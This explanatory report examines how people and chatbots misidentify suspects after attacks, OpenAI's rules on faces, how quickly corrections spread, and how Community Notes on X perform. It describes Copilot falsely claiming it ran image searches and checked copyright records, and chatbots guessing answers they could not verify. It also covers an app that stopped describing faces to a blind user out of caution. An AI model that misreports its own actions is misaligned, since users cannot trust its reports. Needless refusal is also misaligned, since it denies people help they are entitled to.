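People also ask chatbots to authenticate pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) tested seven chatbots on ten photographs by professional photojournalists, asking whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

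A reverse image search compares the colors, shapes and patterns in a picture with those in a database. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for that description, which can fit many pictures. One chatbot identified a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco as a scene from wartime Ukraine, because both scenes matched a description of a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok identified the city in a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice, because it gave too much weight to a T-shirt that said "Venice Beach".

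Most of the chatbots recognized the Vatican but mistook the new pope, Leo XIV, for one of his predecessors, usually Francis. The researchers suggest that the training data contained far more pictures of earlier popes. If so, a chatbot asked to identify a stranger may also tend to name people who appear often in its training data, though this test included too few faces to show that.

A chatbot's answer about whether a picture is real or fake is weak evidence. Every chatbot wrongly labeled at least one of the ten photographs as AI-generated, and one version of ChatGPT mislabeled six. Chatbots also mistake AI-generated pictures for real ones. AFP (2025) found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both labeled a picture of a protest as genuine, although Gemini had produced it. According to Indicator, Full Fact found that Google's AI tools repeated false captions that the site had already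 debunked. Copilot claimed to have run several image searches and consulted copyright records before attributing one picture to a photographer called "John Smith".

### Training a model to decline

Many chatbots guess when they can't find an answer instead of saying so. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested how well eight AI search tools identified and cited news articles in March 2025. According to Futurism, more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers noted that the tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately.

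Models also differ in how often they accept false details in a question. In the test with false details, Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted the falsehood 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The questions concerned events that the BBC had already reported, so the rates may be different in the hours after an attack. But the gap suggests that developers can influence how often a model challenges a question instead of just answering it.

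They can also train a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which can process speech, to refuse to identify people by their voice, even celebrities, according to an OpenAI document quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The model can still recognize famous quotations. If somebody reads out the opening of the Gettysburg Address, it can name Abraham Lincoln from the words. Similarly, a model could read out the name on a uniform in a picture but decline to guess a name from a face.

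Declining to name someone is different from denying that an event happened. CBS News found a dozen Grok replies claiming that Kirk was alive the day after he died, and Perplexity's X account, which the company later removed, called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario". These replies were as unfounded as the wrong names, though they may have sounded cautious. A better answer would say that the police have not identified anyone, give the time of their latest statement and link to it.

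### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI has published several sets of rules that bear on misidentification. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit harassment and defamation. They also ban building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". These last two bans arguably don't cover a user who uploads one photograph an hour after an attack and asks who it shows. The policies also prohibit using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". That probably covers posting an AI-generated face as if it were a photograph of the suspect, but no clause mentions sharpening or unmasking a face.

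The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if it is online somewhere (OpenAI, 2025). They may give generally public information about public figures. The examples involve phone numbers, home addresses and credit card details. This rule protects people from the disclosure of true facts, but Mallinson's problem was a false claim, so a model could follow the rule and still name the wrong person.

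OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 22, 2025) has the strictest rule on pictures. It bars ChatGPT and Sora users from altering pictures or videos of any real person who has not given "explicit consent". Read literally, the rule prohibits sharpening a security camera still of a suspect, removing the mask from a picture of an agent, or repairing a damaged portrait of a dead grandparent, who can't consent.

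OpenAI doesn't seem to apply the rule that literally in its products. The company promotes photo edits that keep a person's "likeness consistent", and it let users of its video generator, Sora, upload pictures of people after attesting that they had consent. In Cooper and Farid's test, ChatGPT removed the senators' masks, and nothing suggests that the senators had agreed. The test shows that the software could produce an unmasked face on request. It doesn't clearly prove that a rule was broken, because the researchers processed the pictures automatically and the rule addressed people using ChatGPT and Sora.

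OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says that if an image is unclear, the model "will do its best to interpret it", though the results may be less accurate. That approach is sensible for a blurry photo of a receipt, but it is risky when the photo shows a suspect.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service. Its 2024 terms bar face recognition by or for American police departments, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The rule does not cover members of the public who try to do police work themselves.

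### Do the rules work?

No published study appears to have tested whether people and models follow these rules during a crisis, or whether the rules reduce misidentification. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's testing of its own image filters, which check the written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that when the company ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, about 1.1% of them got such a picture past the main model's filters to the user. In a mixed category that includes fabricated depictions of real people, the rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for the previous model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

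These low rates are weak evidence about unmasking, because OpenAI doesn't report separate results for real people's faces and the test counts only pictures that its automated grader flags as violations. A picture of an unmasked agent would count as safe if the grader didn't flag it. A more useful test would give each tool photographs of people whose identities are known, ask it to name or unmask them, and record how often it complied and how often it was right.

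### What refusal would cost

The main argument for refusing is that the person who bears the risk isn't the one using the tool. Steven Grove never asked Grok for anything, but he received the threats. The benefit to users is also small, since a face unmasked by AI is a poor basis for a search, and officials or reporters usually publish a reliable name within days.

Refusals also have drawbacks. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on OpenAI's image rules, warns that fear of the worst case can prevent useful work, and that this loss goes unseen. In 2023, when OpenAI was worried that its image analysis might invent names, an app for blind people stopped describing faces to a user named Mosen. Deccan Herald reports that he was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

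Journalists also find these tools useful. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots sometimes point out details he might have missed, such as vegetation or building styles. Several chatbots read blurry signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles and worked out where it was taken. The tools are especially helpful with new footage, which a reverse image search can't match to anything. Postma can check the clues himself, but readers without his training may accept a chatbot's first answer.

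Chatbots can also help ordinary readers, at least when the chatbots are right. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average after they discussed the items with a chatbot. But the researchers had first removed the 6 of 55 items that the chatbot misclassified, which nobody could do during an attack. By the fourth week, participants' unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, so relying on the chatbot may have weakened their own judgment.

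A narrow rule would still allow most of these uses. Describing a face to a blind person doesn't require a name, and neither does working out which street a video shows. When a family restores an old portrait, someone usually remembers the person and can spot errors in the face. The case for refusal is strongest when the person is unknown, the picture comes from a recent attack, and the user wants a name or a reconstruction of the hidden part of the face. In that situation, nobody in the conversation can check the result, and a mistake can harm a stranger.

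Sharpening a suspect's picture is harder to judge, because police publish such pictures so that people will look at them closely. Ordinary enlargement or brightening seems harmless, since it adds no new features. The Model Spec has a principle that could help, although OpenAI wrote it for other material. When users supply restricted content and ask for it in another form, the model may rework what they provided but should not "create or infer missing parts". If the same rule applied to faces, it would allow a brighter copy of the FBI's photograph of Kirk's killer but not Grok's version, which showed a different man.

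## How soon corrections come and what they undo

Limits on chatbots would prevent some of these mistakes, but people can also misidentify someone without a chatbot. The harm from a misidentification depends partly on how soon somebody corrects it and whether the people who believed it change their minds.

### Hours to settle, minutes to spread

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, measured how long it takes to settle a rumor. Journalists on their team followed nine news stories on Twitter in 2014 and 2015, including the Sydney siege, a shooting at Canada's parliament and the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. They picked out widely shared tweets that introduced a rumor and, where they could, marked the later tweet that proved it true or false. The median time to settle a rumor was about two hours for true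 rumors and more than 14 hours for false ones.

Of 330 tweets that introduced rumors, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unresolved. The medians cover only the 129, from 41 separate stories, for which the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumor. Officials or reporters may have settled some of the others later, or somewhere other than Twitter, so the typical wait could have been longer. Some of the stories were also unrelated to any attack, such as whether the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto.

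Posts spread much faster than that. While a rumor remained unsettled, retweets of it came in a burst and tailed off in less than 20 minutes. Fourteen hours is more than 40 times as long. A rumor can outlast any single tweet because people keep writing new ones, but by the time a correction arrives, many of those who shared the early posts have probably stopped following the story. Corrections also spread less. Zubiaga and colleagues found that early tweets supporting an unsettled rumor got by far the most retweets and tweets denying a rumor got the fewest, even when the rumor was false.

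These figures are more than ten years old, and recommendation algorithms can now show a post to new readers hours after it went up, so the 20-minute burst may not describe X today. But posts can still spread widely within hours, like the one that wrongly credited the BBC with a report on Alex Pretti.

### Why a false name takes longer to settle

Disproving a claim is usually harder than proving one. Suppose a post says that the police have arrested a certain man. If they have, a police statement or a court record will settle it, and the police generally want to announce an arrest. If they haven't, there will be no record to cite. Somebody has to think to ask the police, who may decline to discuss a person who isn't a suspect. Their silence is also consistent with having arrested him and planning to announce it later.

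A wrongly accused man can offer an alibi, but it helps only if strangers believe it. Often he is cleared only when investigators identify the real culprit, which also clears everyone else who was wrongly named. In the Kirk case that took two days. Some true rumors are probably leaks of what officials are about to announce, so they would be confirmed quickly whatever the public did. This may explain part of the gap between two hours for true rumors and 14 for false ones.

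People mostly side with a rumor while it is unresolved. Zubiaga and colleagues found that denials outnumbered support only after a false claim had been debunked. Readers also cannot judge a rumor by whether posts offer evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation. Before the rumors were resolved, about 89% of the tweets in the median false rumor offered evidence, compared with 85% in the median true one.

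### What an official denial does

Officials can speed up a correction if they know the facts. Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, followed two false rumors minute by minute. The first began during the Sydney siege, when a radio host reported that police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a suburb with many Muslim residents. News accounts repeated it, and five tweets produced about two thirds of the sharing. The Australian Federal Police denied the raids about 80 minutes after the rumor reached Twitter. A minute later, people were posting 62 denials a minute, 90% of them retweets of the police, and tweets repeating the rumor never again rose above two a minute. But the rumor had almost died out before the denial, which may only have kept it from reviving.

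In the other case, a flight-tracking website showed a WestJet plane sending the code for a hijacking, probably because of an instrument error. Half an hour after the first tweet, people were spreading the rumor 400 times a minute. The airline's staff were nearly sure it was false, but the plane was about to land and they could not contact the pilots. They chose to publish what they knew at once and confirm it a few minutes later. Within about ten minutes, denials rose from fewer than 10 a minute to more than 500, while the rumor began to decline and did not recover. WestJet has since written 100 messages that its executives approved in advance.

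Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that tweet records can't prove the denials caused the decline. They also found that accounts that spread a rumor and then corrected themselves got about half as many retweets for the correction. In their counts for the WestJet case, three aviation and breaking-news accounts got less than a third as many, with 3,146 retweets for spreading the rumor and 908 for denying it. The airline's own denial may have drawn some attention away from theirs.

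Police know whether they are raiding homes, and an airline can find out whether its plane is in trouble, but detectives in the first hours of a manhunt may not know who the killer is, so they can't honestly rule out everyone named online. They can say that they have not identified anybody. That would not show that a particular person is innocent, but it would refute posts that falsely claim police confirmation, like those about Tripathi and the Bend shooting.

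Jung, Ross and Stieglitz (2020), in *Caution*, compared five false rumors from the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, where protests turned violent. They concluded that rumors were most likely to stop when official sources denied them early and forcefully. Only 54 tweets spread a story that protesters had attacked a hospital, while 488 denied it. A rumor that the police were using army tanks spread more widely, with 840 tweets spreading it and 584 denying it. The study covered only rumors that credible sources had denied during the summit, so it could not compare them with rumors that nobody denied.

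One of the five was about a police officer supposedly blinded for life by a firecracker. It led to public calls to find the protester who threw the firecracker, so a false report about a victim can start a hunt for a culprit. Official accounts can also contribute to rumors. A tweet from the Hamburg police helped spread the one about the tank.

### Who corrects whom

Jung and colleagues found that members of the public who corrected rumors usually retweeted an official denial without comment. When they wrote their own corrections, they most often linked to a statement from the emergency services or the press, while some replied directly to the person spreading the rumor or just said it was false. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no statement to link to.

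Arif and colleagues (2017), cited by Jung and colleagues, found that most users who spread a rumor took no corrective action, because they were still unsure about it or felt no need to correct it. So people who post a wrong name are the best placed to reach the audience that saw it, but they often say nothing.

Corrections can also stay within one political camp. In Hamburg, far-right activists celebrated a false report that police had raided a left-wing venue, and left-wing activists denied it. Few accounts connected the two groups, so many of those celebrating probably never saw the denials. *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (Shin, Jian and colleagues, 2016), a study of 330,538 rumor tweets, likewise concluded that people spread false claims among like-minded followers and that Twitter seldom worked as a self-correcting market. This matters for misidentification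 because many false identifications also link the person to a party or cause, as when a post called Michael Mallinson a Democrat.

Even after a source corrects itself, its older posts can keep spreading. Jong and Dückers (2016), in *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo-effects in social media*, analyzed 58,931 tweets from the six hours after an armed man entered a Dutch television studio. They found an "echo effect," in which people kept sharing a source's old tweets after it had posted newer facts. A correction attached to the original post, like a Community Note on X, avoids this problem because it spreads with the post.

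### When a retraction changes minds

Tweet counts don't measure what people believe. In laboratory studies, psychologists often find that false information keeps affecting people's judgments after a clear retraction, which they call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water. They then read that nothing incriminates the company, but they still tend to agree that it dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

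Retracting an accusation against a person can undo much of its effect. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, gave people a list of things that a fictitious man had supposedly done, sometimes including an act of domestic violence, and then retracted that item for some of them. After the retraction, the allegation had no effect on how they rated his character or predicted his behavior, whether or not his name suggested a cultural background stereotypically associated with domestic violence. But there was tentative evidence that the retracted allegation affected how they rated a picture of his face, which may matter when the public knows the accused mainly from a picture.

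In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three similar experiments with about 300 Americans in each. Participants read 27 statements about "John", most of them dull, and rated how likable he was. One statement was that he'd had an affair with his best friend's wife (first experiment), kicked his dog in the head (second) or cut down his neighbors' chestnut tree (third). Retracting the claim appeared to work completely for the affair and the tree. For the dog, John still lost about a fifth as much likability as he did without a retraction (0.31 compared with 1.51). The pooled remaining effect was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09), which is compatible with either no lasting damage or a modest amount.

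Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that false accusations did lasting damage even after they were refuted. They showed Americans mock social media posts about fictional candidates, some of whom were accused of misconduct and then cleared in a second post. In both experiments, which had 437 and 517 participants, people rated the cleared candidates lower than those who were never accused. The gap was 0.56 and 0.50 standard deviations immediately afterward, and 0.27 in both experiments after 20 to 30 minutes. (By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The gap was still 0.27 among the 402 people analyzed two days later.

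Participants in that study were also less likely to choose a cleared candidate in a mock vote. Forgetting the refutation doesn't explain the lower ratings, because they persisted when the researchers counted only the candidates whose posts a participant had remembered correctly. The effects were larger in people who relied more on intuition, knew less about digital media or were younger.

### What a label on a fake video leaves behind

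AI adds a kind of correction that those experiments did not test, a notice that the evidence itself is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-altered videos. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. In a third, with 223 British participants, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

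The second experiment was the most complete. It compared the fake with a real recording of an actor reading the same script, and some participants saw a warning before the video.

| Warning before the video | Guilt after the fake confession | Guilt after the real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

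People who saw a version with noise over the admission gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Relative to that baseline, the unlabelled fake raised the rating by 2.43 points and the fake with a specific warning raised it by 0.91, so the warning removed a bit over 60% of the effect. The remaining 0.91 points equalled 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment.

Some people didn't believe the warning, but even among those who accepted that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% across the three experiments still judged the person guilty because of what it showed. Clark and Lewandowsky point out a possible flaw in the method. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the fake video as a clue from the storyteller. Strangers judging a real man would have no reason to do this, but they could also consult other sources. The groups were also small,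 with only 34 people seeing the fake with a specific warning in the second experiment.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested a situation closer to misidentification. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, participants read about a hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had recognized the driver as a local politician. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered the politician's guilt scores. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores in one experiment and 6% in the other, after allowing for the other factors. But people who saw the warning still considered him guiltier than those who had never watched the video.

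The researchers also tested whether discrediting the invented witness would weaken the video's effect. A voiceover introduced her as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With both the unflattering introduction and the warning, the video still had about half the effect it had with the doctor introduction and no warning. People were more likely to believe the witness when she had an Indian accent instead of a British one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that British listeners may be better at hearing flaws in a synthetic British voice.

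### Why the results differ

Spearing and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the retraction fully worked and the warning only half worked. (Ecker worked on both studies.) If John did not have an affair, nothing is left to explain, but somebody was driving the car in the hit-and-run, and participants who dismissed the accusation had no other culprit. People seem to prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. Mickelberg and colleagues describe experiments about a warehouse fire in which readers kept blaming badly stored flammable materials after a retraction, but stopped when they learned that the cause was arson.

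The dog experiment fits this idea, because John's dog still had an unexplained head injury after the retraction. The chestnut tree example doesn't, because people stopped blaming John even though the tree was still gone. The theory is only part of the answer, but it applies directly to an attack, where there are victims and everyone knows that somebody is responsible. It predicts that saying "it wasn't him" will work worst before the police have a suspect and much better once they name one. That fits the Boston case, but not the Kirk case, where many people rejected the official suspect.

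The corrections also differed in content. "John did NOT have an affair" clears John, but a person can accept "This video is a deepfake" and still conclude that the man probably took a bribe. Similarly, a note that AI generated the unmasked face of the agent who killed Renee Good gives readers a reason to distrust the picture, but a correction that protects Steven Grove of Springfield has to state that he had nothing to do with the shooting.

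Prior suspicion may also matter. Mickelberg and colleagues note that retracted claims seem more persistent when they fit what people already believe, for example about politicians from the opposing party. This could help explain why Cohen and colleagues found lasting damage to candidates for office. But Ecker and Rodricks found no lasting damage even when the accusation matched a stereotype, so the evidence is mixed. If the effect is real, misidentifications that spread as partisan accusations would be the hardest to correct.

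### Before, during or after

Both deepfake studies found that warning people before they see a fake helps. But a specific warning is possible only if somebody already knows that the picture is fake, which is rare in the first hours after an attack. By the time a fact-checker has an answer, the first viewers have seen the picture and moved on.

A general warning can go out at any time. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, it reduced belief in the fake confession almost as much as a specific warning did, but it also reduced belief in the real confession, so they advise against general warnings. A blanket caution after Pretti's death might have led more people to dismiss the bystanders' genuine videos. Mislabeling a real video as fake also reduces belief in it. Telling participants that the real confession was a deepfake lowered their guilt ratings from 2.18 to 1.29.

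A label that appears with the post reaches people while they are deciding whether to believe or share it. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, though, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Labels on social media are often easy to miss, so they may be less effective.

Corrections after exposure can be more precise, because by then people know more. Neither deepfake study compared the same message at different times, and the studies of retractions used different scales and stories, so the results can't be ranked. Warnings before exposure and corrections after it may work best together. In a study described by Spearing and colleagues, warning readers beforehand that AI tools make errors did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. But the warning strengthened a later correction, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. In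 a crisis, that would mean saying early that no name is confirmed, then specifically clearing anyone wrongly accused.

### What a correction doesn't repair

All these experiments measure readers' opinions, and the average opinion can improve greatly without making the accused person safe, because a single person who still believes the accusation can make a threat. The post naming Mallinson drew 992,000 views. If each view came from a different person, a tenth of them believed the post, and corrections later convinced 99% of those believers, about 1,000 people would still think he was a murderer.

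Disbelief may not fully restore a reputation either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which doctored videos of politicians hurt their standing even though viewers found the videos far less believable than genuine articles. Politicians can at least answer on television, but a private person may get no chance to respond, because an employer or neighbor may see the accusation and never mention it.

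Much of the harm happens before any correction. The Tripathi family had been through a night of calls and abuse before corrections outnumbered the accusation. No correction on X could restore the Facebook account that Steven Grove lost.

Deleting an accusation helps the accused person in a way a reply can't, by removing the post itself. On Twitter, as Jung and colleagues explain, deleting a tweet also removed its retweets. In Hamburg, users or the platform eventually removed 33% of the tweets spreading the firecracker rumor and 37% of those spreading the hospital rumor. But screenshots survive, and someone who saw the post before it was deleted isn't told that it was wrong.

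## Community Notes on X: how fast they appear and how much they reduce sharing

A Community Note stays attached to the post it corrects, but it mostly helps people who see the post after the note appears. Its value to a misidentified person therefore depends on how quickly it appears.

### How a note gets onto a post

Contributors need an X account that is at least six months old and a verified phone number, according to Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. They begin by rating other people's notes and can later earn the right to write their own, which they keep only if raters find most of their notes helpful.

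X doesn't simply count votes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The average rating across the system is μ, and i_u measures how generously a user tends to rate. The software infers f_u, the user's position on a scale of opinion, from their past ratings, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. The remaining term, i_n, is the support for the note that neither generosity nor shared opinion explains. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some smaller checks.

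Suppose a post calls the suspect a registered Democrat, as posts about Michael Mallinson did, and a note denies it. If only Democrats rate the note as helpful, the formula attributes their support to shared opinion, i_n stays low, and the public never sees the note. This stops one political camp from publishing notes on its own, but it also means that a note on a partisan accusation needs support from people who may want the accusation to be true.

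The formula also holds back notes with few ratings. If k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average support left after subtracting the other terms, then:

i_n ≈ r̄ × k ÷ (k + 9)

The effect is the same as starting every note with nine ratings of zero. To reach 0.40, a note with 50 ratings needs an average r̄ of 0.47, and a note with ten needs 0.76. A note with five would need 1.12, above the highest possible rating. In practice a note needs about ten ratings, and X's team gives the same figure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Since November 2025, a newer scoring model has also let through some notes with fewer ratings than the main formula requires.

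Laprevotte estimates that new ratings take about 20 minutes to reach the scoring software and that X then holds a successful note back for about 45 minutes before showing it. Raters can still change a note's outcome for two weeks after it is written, and then X locks the outcome.

X displayed 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had met every condition for display except the helpfulness score of 0.40. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that group, 69% received no further ratings after their first three days.

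### What changes once a note appears

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) recorded the views, replies, likes and reposts of 40,078 posts every five minutes. Someone had proposed a note for each post between March and June 2023, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them.

To estimate what would have happened to those posts without a note, the researchers compared each one with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the noted post's history up to the moment of the note, and used any later difference to estimate the note's effect. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

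| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

"Whole life" here runs from the original post to 48 hours after the note. The two columns describe the same avoided reposts, first as a share of those that would have come after the note and then as a share of all of them. If c is the cut in later reposts and s is the share of reposts still to come when the note appears, then:

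cut in total reposts = c × s

Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives about 0.25, so about three quarters of the sharing had already happened by the time the average note appeared.

Notes reduced views much less than they reduced reposts. The average noted post reached 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without the note. In a case like Mallinson's, most of the audience would still have seen the accusation, though later viewers would have seen the note with it. Notes also shortened the chains in which one user reposts from another, which suggests that they have more influence on people who receive a post secondhand than on the author's own followers.

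### The effect of speed

Slaughter and colleagues also sorted the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column below is the cut in total reposts divided by the cut in later reposts.

| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Reposts avoided per post | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 673 | 50% |
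| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 285 | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 95 | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2% |

Notes that appeared on the second day discouraged readers from sharing almost as well as those from the first 12 hours, but they prevented much less sharing overall because little was left to prevent. In the slowest group, the estimated effect on reposts was too small to distinguish from zero, and posts gained 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected. A very late note may draw attention to an accusation that people had stopped reading.

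The researchers stress that these differences are associations. Posts that get a quick note may also be more popular or more obviously false, and either could affect how readers respond. The analysis needed at least an hour of data from before the note, so it doesn't cover notes that appear within the first hour, when a wrong name can spread fastest. If an instant note reduced sharing by about the same proportion as notes in the fastest group, it would prevent only roughly half of all reposts, though this is an extrapolation.

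Other patterns in the data are encouraging for misidentification cases. Notes reduced later reposts by 50.7% on posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% on posts with only text. The reductions were largest when the note's author reported altered media or misleading satire, categories that would cover an AI-generated face and the Sam Hyde hoax. Notes in simple language were also more effective than those in difficult language. These are associations too, but there is no downside to writing "This is not the suspect" plainly.

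### Why an earlier study found no effect

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* They studied 30,267 English tweets posted before and after the platform made notes visible, first to US users in October 2022 and then worldwide that December.

After the American launch, misleading tweets with a displayed note got 35.5% fewer retweets than expected from the trend in misleading tweets without one. But retweets also fell by 39.5% on tweets that contributors had marked as not misleading, and Twitter never displayed notes on those. Something else must have lowered sharing on both, such as a change in the platform or in the kind of tweets that contributors chose.

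Chuai and colleagues blamed the delay before notes appeared, which averaged 2.85 days after the American launch and 2.23 days after the worldwide one. The fastest note in their data took 80.2 minutes to appear, whereas other researchers had found that a typical tweet gets half of its views within 79.5 minutes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chuai and colleagues had only each tweet's final count of retweets and likes, so they could not see whether sharing slowed after a note appeared. Their direct comparison of misleading tweets that had displayed notes with tweets marked as not misleading works out to 17% fewer retweets for the American launch, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% fewer to 17% more. The 11.6% reduction that Slaughter's team found lies well inside that range, so the earlier study could easily have missed it. Slaughter and colleagues also cite independent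 support for the drop after a note appears. A different analysis, on which Chuai also worked, put the fall in reposts at between 45.6% and 55.2% for the same four months of 2023.

The comparison with a typical tweet was also too pessimistic. Posts that receive notes tend to be popular, and a quarter of their sharing came after the average note appeared. The posts most likely to ruin a stranger's reputation probably keep spreading longer than most, which gives a note more time to reduce sharing.

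### Where the hours go

For notes written between January 2023 and May 2025, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a post received its first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some posts waited days or weeks. Notes that were rated "helpful" reached that status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written, so most of the typical wait came before anyone wrote the note that X eventually displayed.

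*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied 30,791 notes on health claims, which surged around outbreaks and policy announcements. The first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and raters needed another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. A quarter of the posts had a note within 3.4 hours.

Community Notes are slower with AI-generated material. In CONVEX, a dataset of notes about images and videos, Chrysidis and colleagues found that the first note on an AI-generated image was proposed after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned image. For videos, the medians were 11.3 and 9.1 hours. The wait for raters adds to these times. One reason for the difference may be that a reverse image search cannot find an original for an invented face.

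Raters agree more often on notes about AI-generated material than on notes about miscaptioned material. Among posts with notes, raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36.2% of those with AI-generated videos, compared with 29.5% of those with miscaptioned videos. The gap for images was small, at 30.5% and 28.4%. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters have something concrete to agree on because AI pictures contain visible flaws and note writers can cite detection tools. If so, the advantage may shrink as the flaws disappear.

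A note correcting a wrong name may be harder to write than one correcting a misleading picture. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that writers can often refute misleading media with an example, such as a link to the original photograph, but more often relied on professional fact-checkers for claims that are part of a larger story. At least 5% of English notes linked to a fact-check, with a share of 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no fact-check to link to.

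None of these studies separates out posts about attacks, but the 2013 and 2025 cases illustrate the effect of a typical delay. The claim that police had identified Sunil Tripathi as a Boston bomber appeared on Twitter at 2:43am. A note that took the median 15.3 hours would have appeared at about 6pm, some 11 hours after the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects. In the Kirk case, no suspect was named for two days, so a note at that speed could have protected Mallinson for about a day. Notes are more useful when the search for the culprit lasts longer, though a long search also gives people more time to accuse somebody.

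### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can connect programs that receive posts from X and propose notes on them. X selects the posts partly from users' requests for a note and partly from replies such as "@grok is this true?". Each program must first pass tests on 50 trial notes, and at least 95% of its links must work. X then sets a daily limit of up to 500 notes, depending on how raters judge the program's work. The programs cannot display notes themselves, because human contributors rate their notes like anybody else's.

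Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers may not account for the whole increase, because X also introduced its newer scoring model during that year, which lets through notes with fewer ratings.

The main AI writer is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. It saves raters' time by deleting its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

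The Community Writer runs on two versions of Grok, the chatbot that in 2025 identified Mallinson to X users as the suspect, but a proposed note has to pass more checks than a chatbot's reply. Other AI models review each draft. If a draft says that a picture is out of context, the linked source must contain exactly the same picture, a rule that suits miscaptioned photographs. People then have to agree that the note is helpful. A false news report could still mislead both the program and the raters, as the sham Australian site misled Grok about the hero of Bondi Beach.

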